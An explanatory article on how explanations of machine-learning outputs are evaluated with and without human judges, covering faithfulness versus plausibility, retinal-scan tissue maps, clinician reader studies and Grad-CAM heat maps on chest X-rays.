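# Human evaluation of explanations from machine-learning systems

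## What an explanation is and which of its properties need human judges

Human evaluation of explanations means testing on people the material meant to explain a machine-learning system's outputs, such as coloured overlays on images, highlighted words or written reasons. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has fitted to examples. Large neural networks have so many of these numbers that nobody can tell from them why a particular X-ray was classified as pneumonia. The research field of explainable AI, or XAI, tries to explain such outputs. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. But Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in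 *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a human study in only 0.7% of 18,254 papers on explainable AI.

Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand. This definition contains two requirements that need different tests. A researcher can, in principle, investigate whether the presentation matches the model without asking anyone's opinion. Whether a human can understand it depends on the person, since an explanation that is immediately clear to a radiologist may mean nothing to the patient.

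### Heat maps and segmentation maps

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, it computes a score for "dog", "fox", "cat" and so on, and predicts the category with the highest score. A heat map lays colour over the photograph, warm where the pixels supposedly influenced the prediction most and cool where they mattered little. Some methods for making heat maps compute how much the "dog" score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others slide a grey square across the photograph and record how far the score falls at each position.

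A segmentation map of the same photograph labels every pixel as dog, grass or fence. People can easily mistake it for a heat map because the two look rather alike, but it is a claim about the scene, whereas the heat map is a claim about the classifier.

A segmentation map can play three roles in a system. Often it is the final output. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) point out in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond* that radiologists and surgeons need accurate boundaries of anatomical structures, and a model that draws those boundaries correctly has done its job. Such a model may also need explaining. In one example they describe, a heat map of the segmentation showed that a network had labelled part of an image as sky largely because there were trees nearby.

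In other systems the segmentation map is an intermediate step. One network labels the pixels, and a second network computes a decision from the labels alone. Sometimes the map is used to explain another output, as when a developer displays the outline of the dog as the reason for the prediction "dog". Nauta and colleagues list segmentation among the types of explanation under the heading "localization", their term for explanations that mark each feature as either relevant or irrelevant. The same map can be both an intermediate step and an explanation, as when a clinician sees the tissue labels from which a second network computed its advice.

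A map can be accurate without explaining the prediction, so the two need separate checks. To check accuracy, a researcher compares the map's labels with outlines drawn by people, who disagree about where the outline goes, especially in medical images. But suppose the classifier had learned to label any photograph of a lawn "dog" because most dogs in its training photographs stood on one. The map could outline the dog perfectly, and the viewer would still learn nothing true from it about why the classifier made its prediction.

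In the two-network system, the relation is almost the reverse. If the first network mislabels a patch of tissue, the map is inaccurate, but it is still an exact record of what the second network received, and the mistake is what a reviewer would want to find. However, the map shows only the information available to the second network, not which labels determined the decision.

### Three kinds of evaluation

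*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way of sorting tests of explanations, which is by who takes part and how close the task is to real work.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's first kind of evaluation, application-grounded evaluation, uses real experts on real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the explanation at hand, and the researcher measures whether the doctors find more errors or learn new facts. A shortened version of the task still qualifies if experts do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

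Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one and that lay people can usually do. Studies can therefore recruit more participants at lower cost. This approach suits general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best under time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim give several examples. In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an explanation and an output, and must say what to change to get a different output. Forward simulation matters most for later studies. In this task, a person sees an input and its explanation and must state what the model will output, whether or not the model is right. If a classifier labels a dog as a fox, the correct answer is "fox". The score is the share of cases in which the person's answer matches the model's output, so random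 guessing between two options scores about 50%.

Functionally-grounded evaluation, often shortened to "functional evaluation", has no participants. A researcher chooses a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, and computes it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate for a class of models that human experiments have already validated, a condition that much later work has ignored. They add that it may also suit a method too immature to test on people, or a situation in which experiments on people would be unethical. A score for brevity is good evidence of an explanation's quality only if somebody has shown that brevity helps readers.

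Nauta and colleagues collect objections to user studies from the literature. User studies favour simple explanations that resemble what users already expect over those that track the network more closely. Their results rarely replicate, and small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, too many for any panel to look at. These objections are strong when participants are asked whether an explanation is correct, but much weaker when the question is whether people learned anything from it.

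### Faithful without being plausible, plausible without being faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two terms that recur throughout this debate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still splits the evaluation of explanations under these two headings.

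Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built a small example that pulls the two apart. They took a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit i the model computes a score by multiplying the brightness x of every pixel j by a weight w and adding up the results:

score(i) = w(i,1)·x(1) + w(i,2)·x(2) + … + w(i,d)·x(d)

The model predicts the digit with the highest score. Since the model only adds these products, a heat map of them is a faithful explanation by construction. On the original model, the map was also plausible. Wang and Wang scored it with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the hottest pixel falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. The map passed on 100% of the images.

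Then they changed the weights of one pixel, in the top left corner, so that it contributed most to every digit's score. All the scores rose by the same amount, so the highest-scoring digit never changed and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The heat map was still faithful, because it was still the exact list of products, but any human judge would reject it because its hottest point was now in an empty corner. The Pointing Game result fell from 100% to 0%.

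Applying an edge detector to the same digit shows the opposite case. An edge detector is an image-processing routine that traces outlines where light meets dark. Its output closely follows the strokes of a 7, so it would do well in the Pointing Game, as Wang and Wang note, and people would find it sensible. But the output doesn't depend on the classifier, so it would be identical for a different classifier or an untrained one.

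The corner pixel, however, raises every digit's score equally, so it plays no part in the choice of 7 over 1. A map of the *difference* between those two scores would leave the corner dark and would presumably look sensible again. The original map faithfully shows what adds up to the score but is of little help in explaining why the model chose 7 rather than 1. Any claim that an explanation is faithful has to specify what it is faithful to, and someone looking at a heat map will seldom know what it is meant to explain.

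*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test in which researchers replace a trained model's weights with random ones, either cumulatively, layer by layer, or one layer at a time, and then redraw the heat map. If the new map closely resembles the old one, the map cannot depend on anything the model learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses this test, computing the correlation between maps before and after randomisation. Passing shows that a map is sensitive to the weights, which Nauta and colleagues call a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness, since a map can change when the model changes and be wrong both times.

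### Why opinion cannot settle faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Their main argument is that a person would have to know the model's reasoning to judge whether an explanation reflects it, and anyone who knew that reasoning would not need the explanation. So when people are asked whether a heat map is right, they report whether it looks right, which is plausibility.

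They extend the argument to human-drawn answer keys. Suppose a researcher scores a heat map by how much it overlaps with the region that annotators said *ought* to matter. When the model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should show the bad reasoning behind it, and will therefore differ from the key.

Even when people make better decisions with an explanation, the explanation may be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon find the answers with sensible-looking highlights more convincing, so they accept those, reject the others, and do better at their task. The explanations are useful, but every one is false because the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached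 its answer.

Human opinion seems unable to establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but computational measures may not establish it either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

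A popular measure for images can be badly misleading. The researcher masks pixels in order, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and watches the model's score. A fast drop is supposed to mean that the map identified the important pixels. When Wang and Wang ran this test on a standard image network, masking pixels at random produced a faster drop than following Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method. A likely reason is that masking produces images unlike anything in the training data, which may itself lower the score, a problem Nauta and colleagues discuss in general terms. Retraining the model on masked images avoids this problem, but the test then evaluates a different model.

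The most secure tests avoid the problem by using cases where the correct explanation is known in advance. A researcher can apply the explanation method to a simple model whose workings are transparent. Alternatively, the researcher can invent a dataset in which only one feature separates the classes, such as the colour of artificial flowers, and check that the explanation identifies that feature. The second test still assumes that the model learned the intended feature, and high accuracy is good but not conclusive evidence that it did.

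Jacovi and Goldberg themselves soften this position in two ways. They think strict faithfulness is unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and so must depart from the model somewhere, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same graded view. Jacovi and Goldberg also mention forward simulation, without objection, as a way to find out which decision an explanation implies when the explanation is not itself a program that can be run. In that test, people guess the model's outputs, and researchers check the guesses against the actual outputs without asking for anyone's opinion. A match shows that the explanation carried information about the output. But two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, so even perfect guessing does not establish that the explanation is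 faithful.

### Which properties need a person, and which person

Faithfulness and plausibility are two of many properties an explanation can have. Nauta and colleagues identify twelve in the literature. Six concern the explanation's content (correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity), three its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence), and three the user (context, coherence and controllability). The table regroups the ones that matter most for human testing under everyday names.

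| Property | Names among the twelve | What computation can establish | Whether a person is needed, and which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Correctness | Can expose failures; can confirm a match only where the model's true reasoning is known | None as a judge |
| Stability | Consistency, continuity | Nearly everything | None |
| Compactness | Compactness | The size of the explanation | A member of the intended audience, to find out what size is too much |
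| Plausibility | Coherence | Overlap with answers that people gave earlier | Someone who knows the subject, such as a radiologist for X-rays |
| Comprehensibility | Covariate complexity, composition | Whether parts of the explanation match concepts that people have labelled | A member of the intended audience |
| Usefulness for a decision | Context | Rough simulations only | The person who makes the decision, while making it |

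Stability is the easiest property to test, and it needs no human judges. Identical inputs should get identical explanations, and a tiny change to the input should not change the explanation much. A researcher adds a little noise to the photograph, confirms that the prediction has stayed the same, and measures how similar the two heat maps are. A good result means little by itself, however, since the edge detector is about as stable as a method can be.

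A computer can also measure compactness, by counting the highlighted words or the steps from the top of a decision tree to its answer. But size matters only because human attention is limited, and the limit depends on the situation. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at the bedside, where the explanation has to be quick to read, with scientific work, where the user may willingly spend hours on it. People like the eventual users therefore have to judge how large an explanation can be.

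The sources differ on whether plausibility needs human judges. Nauta and colleagues list many papers that computed it, mostly by comparing explanations with a reference answer based on domain knowledge. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a benchmark for explanations that work by pointing to typical examples, scores seven of the twelve properties automatically and leaves coherence and context to user studies. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a reference answer is itself a human judgement collected earlier.

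*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to scoring explanations against a single human reference when a task is ambiguous or subjective, because several explanations may be valid. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, add that word-overlap measures can give a high score to an explanation that uses the same words to mean something else, and a low score to a good paraphrase.

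The choice of judge also matters. A lay person can tell that a heat map for "dog" should fall on the dog, but only someone trained in chest imaging can tell whether a highlighted patch at the base of a lung is where one would look for fluid. When that expert rejects the map, they cannot tell by looking at it whether the explanation method misdescribed a sound model or correctly described a bad one.

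Comprehensibility, which has no single entry among the twelve, covers whether the elements of an explanation mean anything to the reader and whether their arrangement is clear. Programs can approximate a test of the first part, for instance by checking that a learned "beak" feature coincides with regions that people have labelled as beaks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* shows why an approximation may not be enough. It discusses systems in which one component turns a model's internal state into text and another turns the text back into the internal state. If the second component recovers the state, the text must have contained the information. But the text could be a private code, made of nonsense strings in which each word stands for some direction in the model's internal space. The automatic score would then be excellent even though a human reader would learn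 nothing from the text. Only having someone from the intended audience try to understand it would expose the failure.

Usefulness is the most demanding of the six properties. Schlegel and colleagues define it as what an explanation adds to the bare prediction when a person has to make a decision. They imagine a social-media user who sees a claim flagged as misleading, together with an explanation. The user may find the explanation convincing and still share the claim. Evaluators would miss this if they only collected ratings of the explanation, so they have to observe the decision. Some automatic substitutes exist. For an explanation such as "your loan would have gone through with a higher income", one can estimate how hard the advice would be to follow, but the estimate rests on assumptions about the applicant that only applicants can confirm.

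Of the remaining properties, completeness and contrastivity are well suited to computation. A program can check whether the highlighted region alone is enough to reproduce the prediction, or whether the map for "dog" differs from the map for "fox". Confidence can be partly computed by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, although people are poor at interpreting probabilities. Controllability, the user's ability to correct or question an explanation, makes little sense without a user. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) makes a similar distinction between properties that require studying the people who receive explanations and properties that a researcher can measure without them.

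### The two links, and why the decision should be out of sight

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, say that for an explanation to fulfil its promise, it must accurately reflect the model, and that accuracy must then lead to understanding in a person. They judge that a large literature has examined the first step but that the second is largely untested, so they ran an experiment with explanations of known correctness.

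Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in the other. The edge detector fails at the first link, so whatever viewers learn from it is not about the model. The private code could pass the first but would fail at the second. A researcher who tests only people may therefore be measuring how well they absorbed something false, and one who tests only the model may be improving a property that no reader will notice.

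The second link is hard to test, mainly because most deployed systems show the model's decision and the explanation together. Suppose a person sees the photograph, the word "dog" and a heat map, and is asked whether the model got it right. If they can see a dog in the photograph, they say yes, and would have said yes if the map had been blank. If they can't tell what the photograph contains, agreeing is still the easiest response, because the word is in front of them and almost any pattern of colours will seem to support it. In both cases the rate of agreement reflects the model's accuracy and the viewer's readiness to agree, and doesn't show what the map contributed.

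*HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, uses two tasks to address confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and report how confident they are in the prediction. *HIVE* treats the result as a measure of this bias. In the distinction task, its main test, participants have to reason about several explanations at once, so they cannot just go along with a single suggestion.

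Forward simulation goes further by hiding the decision. The person has to predict it, and if the explanation is the only source of information about it, a score above chance must come from the explanation. Hiding the decision does little good if people can guess it from the input, as anyone could guess "dog" from the animal in the dog photograph. *HIVE* therefore used bird species that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and Baer and colleagues used artificial curves that nobody had prior knowledge of.

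## Clinicians inspecting tissue maps of retinal scans

In 2018 the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London presented a system that suggests how urgently a patient should see an eye specialist. The system first converts a scan of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, into a segmentation map, then bases its suggestion on that map. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) argued that clinicians could inspect the map rather than simply receive a diagnosis.

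The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which works rather like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light. Each scan is a block of 128 slices through the macula, the central part of the retina needed for sharp colour vision.

A segmentation network labels every point in this block with one of 15 classes. Some are normal layers, some are signs of disease, such as fluid inside the retina, and three are image faults, such as the gap left by a blink. To train the network, ophthalmologists outlined the tissues by hand in about three slices of each of 877 scans. De Fauw and colleagues estimate that this took as much work as outlining 21 scans completely, and it let them cover a far wider range of eyes.

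A classification network then receives the finished map but not the scan. It computes probabilities for ten diagnoses and for four referral decisions: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. Urgent cases mainly involve choroidal neovascularisation, in which new blood vessels grow from the layer beneath the retina and can quickly destroy sight. The network was trained on maps of 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, with diagnoses taken from clinical notes and specialist review.

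De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 other patients, using later medical records to establish the correct referral for each. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Four retina specialists and four optometrists read the same scans, and the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. The other six did significantly worse than the system, although several did about as well as it did when they could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes.

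The researchers also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, without a map. It had the same error rate, 5.5%, so the map made no difference to accuracy and has to be justified by other benefits.

### Five maps and a new scanner

In some parts of a scan, even a specialist cannot tell from the image which tissue is present. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the segmentation network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training scans. Each copy produces a complete map. The five maps agree where the image is clear but may differ in plausible ways where it is poor. The viewer can play the maps one after another like a video, so that only the regions where they differ change. Five copies of the classification network process each map, and the system averages the 25 results.

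All five copies learned from the same 877 scans, so their maps can agree and still be wrong. A clinician who looked only at the regions where the maps differ would miss these shared mistakes.

The maps helped the researchers find the cause of errors when they tried a different brand of scanner, whose images have higher contrast. The system's referrals were wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients. The maps showed that the segmentation network had labelled unfamiliar structures as additional layers of retina, and that its five versions produced very different results. The researchers retrained this network with 152 more hand-outlined scans from the new device and left the classification network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four of the 116 patients.

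With a single network, the developers would have seen the wrong referrals but not whether the system was misreading the image or misjudging the disease. The tissue map suggested that it was misreading the image, and the repair, which used no new diagnoses as training data, confirmed this. However, the developers already knew about the failure from the error rate. A clinician with one patient has no error rate and would have to notice the problem from the maps.

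### What the map explains

Since the classification network receives only the maps, a sign of disease missing from all five cannot have influenced the referral. Few explanations support such a strong claim. De Fauw and colleagues also trained the two networks separately. The segmentation network learned only to reproduce the ophthalmologists' outlines, so its training did not reward it for adding signals to the map that only the classification network could use.

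The classification network receives a coarser version of the tissue map than the clinician sees, with 43 slices instead of 128, so a tiny feature that the clinician can see in one slice may barely appear in the network's input.

The bigger gap is between the map and the diagnosis. In one published example, an 84-year-old man had geographic atrophy, a loss of retinal tissue, and the correct referral was routine. The system suggested an urgent referral because of possible new blood vessels. His map contained a patch of material under the retina that can be a remnant of earlier vessel growth. A reviewer could reasonably suspect that this patch prompted the suggestion, and could check the patch against the scan. But the map contained many other labels, and it does not show how the classification network weighed them.

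The exceptions are drusen, deposits that are an early sign of macular degeneration, and epiretinal membrane, a film of tissue on the retina's inner surface. For these two conditions, De Fauw and colleagues measured the volume of the relevant tissue in the map and applied a threshold, a rule that anyone with the map can check. These predictions were the least accurate of the ten, but the system still ranked an affected eye above an unaffected one about 97% of the time.

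The map also discards information. Each point gets one label, so two pockets of fluid that look quite different in the scan look the same in the map. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the approach unsuitable when a diagnosis depends on more than tissue type, and suggest giving each point several labels or adding a channel for continuous features such as inflammation. The loss seems to have done little harm for these retinal referrals, since the network that worked from the raw scan made no fewer errors.

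The 2018 study did not test whether clinicians can use the map. According to its methods and supplement, the experts read scans, retinal photographs and notes, and none worked from a tissue map. De Fauw and colleagues wrote that the display "may also allow clinicians to discard" a suggestion when a poor image has spoiled the map, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their viewer also shows the referral suggestion and the diagnosis probabilities on the same screen as the map, so a clinician would see the answer and the explanation together.

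*Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025) describes a later trial of referrals from community optometrists. The trial included a diagnostic accuracy study of the same system, which assessed the system's recommendations but not how much the map helps clinicians.

### Optometrists with the map and the diagnosis

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) came closest to the missing test in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*. They used the system's own outputs in a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. Thirty Moorfields optometrists who had never used the system diagnosed 30 patients from the 2018 test set.

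For ten patients, the optometrists saw the scan, a retinal photograph and basic clinical details. For another ten, they also saw a bar chart of the system's diagnosis and referral probabilities. For a further ten, they saw the bar chart and the segmentation map, overlaid in colour on every slice of the scan. Different groups of optometrists saw the three formats in different orders.

Carmichael and colleagues chose cases so that the system was wrong in 20% and ambiguous in 40%. In the final analysis, its diagnosis disagreed with the reference diagnosis in 30%. Such cases are rare in ordinary use.

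The optometrists' answers agreed with the reference diagnosis 81% of the time without AI, 75% with the system's diagnosis, and 68% with both the diagnosis and the map. Yet the optometrists reported more trust in the AI when they had the map, so researchers who measured only trust would have concluded that the map was an improvement.

When the system was right, the optometrists did worse with the map, giving 174 correct answers out of 210 compared with 199 out of 210 without it. When the system was wrong, they repeated its wrong diagnosis in 58 of 90 answers without the map and 53 of 90 with it. Overreliance, which means following a model's decision when it is wrong, was therefore severe in both formats. The map made no significant difference to it, so the counts don't support the idea that the map made wrong diagnoses more persuasive.

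Two patients account for much of the fall, with 16 of the 25 additional errors. One had a normal retina, which the system classified correctly, but the map marked small areas of epiretinal membrane. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. The other had dry macular degeneration, which the system also identified correctly, but the map marked possible fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the more urgent wet form. The matched patients, shown without a map, were each misdiagnosed by only one optometrist.

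The map was arguably accurate in both cases. The people who outlined tissues for the segmentation network had instructions to mark any trace of membrane, whether or not it mattered clinically. The classification network was trained on clinical diagnoses, so it could learn to disregard such traces. The optometrists saw the trace but could not see why the system disregarded it. If the display had shown how much membrane counts as disease, some might have answered differently.

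Some of these "errors" are also debatable. Carmichael and colleagues say that even specialists could have defended the alternative diagnoses for both patients.

A more serious weakness of the study is that each patient appeared in only one format. The researchers matched patients across formats by diagnosis and difficulty, but eyes still differ, and with ten patients per format, a couple of unusual ones can change the result substantially. I therefore take the study as good evidence that an accurate map can mislead trained readers, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in a clinic. A more typical mix of patients would not necessarily stop maps from misleading readers, because this happened in cases the system got right, which are the great majority in practice.

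Two features of the original proposal also remain untested. The optometrists saw only an average of the five maps, so they couldn't see the disagreement among them that was supposed to reveal ambiguity. Every map they saw had the system's diagnosis beside it.

### Testing the map on its own

A direct test would withhold the system's suggestion and plant errors in some of the maps. Clinicians would review patients whose later records establish the correct referral. They would see some patients with the scan alone, some with the scan and the map, and some with the scan, the map and the suggestion. Across the group of clinicians, every patient would appear in every format, which would avoid the weakness in the optometrist study.

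The researcher has altered a fraction of the maps by erasing a pocket of fluid, changing the label of a deposit, or adding a false layer like those that appeared with the new scanner. Because the classification network takes only the map as input, the researcher can run it on each altered map to find out whether the error changes the referral. Clinicians need to catch errors that change it, for example from "urgent" to "observation only", but not stray labels that leave it unchanged.

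The clinicians would mark any region where they believe the map is wrong and then choose a referral. Their marks would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate on the intact maps. Their referrals would show whether detecting errors helps the patient. The two results could easily differ, since a clinician who reads the scan carefully might refer the patient correctly without noticing that the map was wrong.

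Withholding the suggestion matters because the suggestion will tend to fit the faulty map. If the map misses fluid, the classification network will probably suggest a less urgent referral, and the clinician will see the same mistake in both. Comparing the formats would show how many errors clinicians miss for this reason. One could also show clinicians the map without the scan, to measure how much of the information they need remains after the scan is reduced to 15 labels.

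Planting errors is necessary because natural ones are rare. At an error rate of 5.5%, a session with 60 patients would contain about three wrong referrals. But if planted errors are frequent, clinicians will become more suspicious than they would be at work, so a realistic study needs a low rate and many readings. The original network's maps from the new scanner would also be useful, since they contain real failures.

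Even this experiment would not show whether the map explains the classification network's reasoning. Researchers could ask clinicians to predict the system's referral from the map, but anyone trained in retinal disease would recognize a map full of new blood vessels as an urgent case. This problem is called leakage. The explanation gives away the withheld decision, so guessing it correctly does not show that the clinician understands the network's reasoning.

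### Evidence maps for diabetic retinopathy

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, had better results with another kind of map. They studied diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina, using colour photographs of the back of the eye. Their model processes a photograph as many small overlapping squares and computes a number for each square, e, for how strongly it suggests disease. The score for the whole photograph is the average over all N squares:

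score = (e(1) + e(2) + … + e(N)) / N

A heat map of these numbers is faithful by construction, like the map of products in the linear digit model. It shows a clinician exactly how the squares add up to the score, but not why a particular square got its number. The opaque step comes later with the tissue map, where a clinician can check each label against the scan but can't see how the labels lead to a referral.

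A map with thousands of faint contributions would be of little use to a reader, so the training procedure added a penalty for large numbers:

loss = classification error + λ · (|e(1)| + |e(2)| + … + |e(N)|)

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty, which pushes the numbers towards zero so that only a few squares stand out. With this restriction, the model classified 90.6% of its test photographs correctly, slightly below the 91.4% for a standard network. When the researchers drew boxes around the squares with the strongest evidence, 96% of the boxes contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked, but only 78% did for eyes with mild disease.

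Six ophthalmologists then judged whether eyes were diseased in three tasks of 60 photographs each. They worked without AI in one task, saw the model's prediction and confidence in another, and saw both of these plus up to 12 boxes in the last. Each set contained equal numbers of healthy eyes, mild cases and moderate cases. The researchers picked photographs so that the model correctly classified exactly 75% of each group. Three of the six ophthalmologists were also study authors.

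| Measure | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came with the prediction alone. A reader who simply copied the model would have scored 75%, which is about what the ophthalmologists managed with the prediction, and their 78.6% with the boxes is not clearly better. Mild disease is where the boxes look most useful, but the difference between 61.7% and 73.3% was not statistically significant. And 73.3% is again close to what copying would have achieved, so the boxes may have worked by persuading readers to accept the model's answer. (The introduction to the study gives the improvement for mild disease as 17.5%, but that number matches the overall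 gain, from 61.1% to 78.6%.)

The result for speed is stronger. The prediction alone saved no time, but adding the boxes saved about four seconds per photograph. Djoumessi and colleagues don't mention varying the order of the tasks, so practice may have contributed, but it should also have shortened the task with the prediction alone. Most likely, the boxes saved time because early signs of the disease are tiny and the boxes showed readers where to zoom in. This helps readers without requiring them to understand the model. A separate program that found damaged spots, with no connection to the prediction, might have saved as much time.

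Djoumessi and colleagues also conclude that the model's mistakes did not harm the readers' decisions. They found no significant change in accuracy on the photographs the model got wrong. But there were only 15 of these per task, or 90 readings, and moderate harm could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

The grading rule may partly explain why marking small abnormalities misled the optometrists at Moorfields but not these ophthalmologists. Djoumessi and colleagues told their readers to call an eye diseased even if it showed only mild signs, so a tiny lesion usually counted, whereas a trace of membrane at Moorfields did not. The same problem did appear in a separate check, in which two clinicians looked at 30 healthy eyes that the model had confidently called diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities related to the disease, but these were too few or too slight for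 a diagnosis.

No reader in this study saw the boxes without the prediction, so the study cannot separate their effects. The effects of explanation and prediction are even harder to separate in *Artificial intelligence based prediction of first recurrence*, which gave twenty ophthalmologists different information about patients with wet macular degeneration in each of five reading sessions. The model's estimate of recurrence risk and a Grad-CAM heat map both first appeared in the fifth session, so any change in the readers' performance there could have come from the estimate, the map or practice in the four earlier sessions.

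## Comparing heat maps of chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines

Unlike the tissue maps at Moorfields, the heat maps in that last study play no part in the network's scoring. The method that produces them, Grad-CAM, computes each map after the network has scored the image. Developers can therefore add Grad-CAM to many existing image classifiers without asking anyone to draw outlines for training. Researchers can still collect outlines from experts afterwards and check whether the heat falls inside them, as they have done with chest X-rays.

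### How Grad-CAM turns a score into a region

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image in many successive layers. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image.

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a high score for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every grid, meaning how fast the score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly. The average gradient over a grid becomes that grid's weight, so a pattern that raises the effusion score gets a positive weight and a pattern that lowers it gets a negative one. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted grids and replaces any negative total with zero:

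weight(k) = average over all cells of the gradient of the score with respect to A(k, cell)

heat(cell) = max(0, weight(1)·A(1, cell) + … + weight(K)·A(K, cell))

Here A(k, cell) is the value of grid k at that cell, and K is the number of grids. In the main chest X-ray benchmark, the resulting map was only 14 by 14 cells. Software stretched it over an X-ray that was usually about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covered a square roughly 143 pixels wide, although the smooth colours make the map look more detailed.

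A heat map has no definite edge, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off before comparing it with a radiologist's outline. The software rescales the heat to run from 0 to 1 and keeps every pixel above the cut-off. Otsu's method, a common way to choose the cut-off, picks the value that maximises the variance between the hot pixels and the cool ones. Because of the rescaling, even a map with very little heat produces a region and a hottest pixel.

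### Intersection over union and the hit rate

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. The hit rate, a less strict measure, is the share of maps whose hottest pixel falls inside the radiologist's outline, as in the Pointing Game.

A heat map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an X-ray is divided into 100 equal squares and a radiologist's outline of a lung nodule fills 4 of them. If the heat map's region fills 25 squares, including those 4, its IoU is 4/25, or 0.16, but the map still scores a hit if its hottest pixel lies inside the outline. Another map might mark 6 squares, 3 of them inside the outline. Its region and the outline together cover 7 squares, so its IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, but it scores a miss if its hottest pixel lies just outside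 the outline.

The hit rate is probably more relevant for a clinician who only wants to know where to look. IoU matters more if the clinician will take the coloured area as the extent of the disease.

### Seven methods against radiologists

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues used both measures in a benchmark released as a preprint in 2021. It later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. They tested seven heat-map methods on networks that detect ten findings, including an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, and support devices such as pacemakers and breathing tubes.

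Two radiologists outlined the findings on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. This second group's scores against the reference provide a human benchmark for the heat maps. Without it, the maps' scores would be hard to interpret, because radiologists draw boundaries differently. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which the second group scored highest, its average IoU was only 0.72.

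Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six methods, so Saporta and colleagues used it for the main comparison, with the DenseNet-121 network design. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The hit rate was significantly worse for seven findings and significantly better for none.

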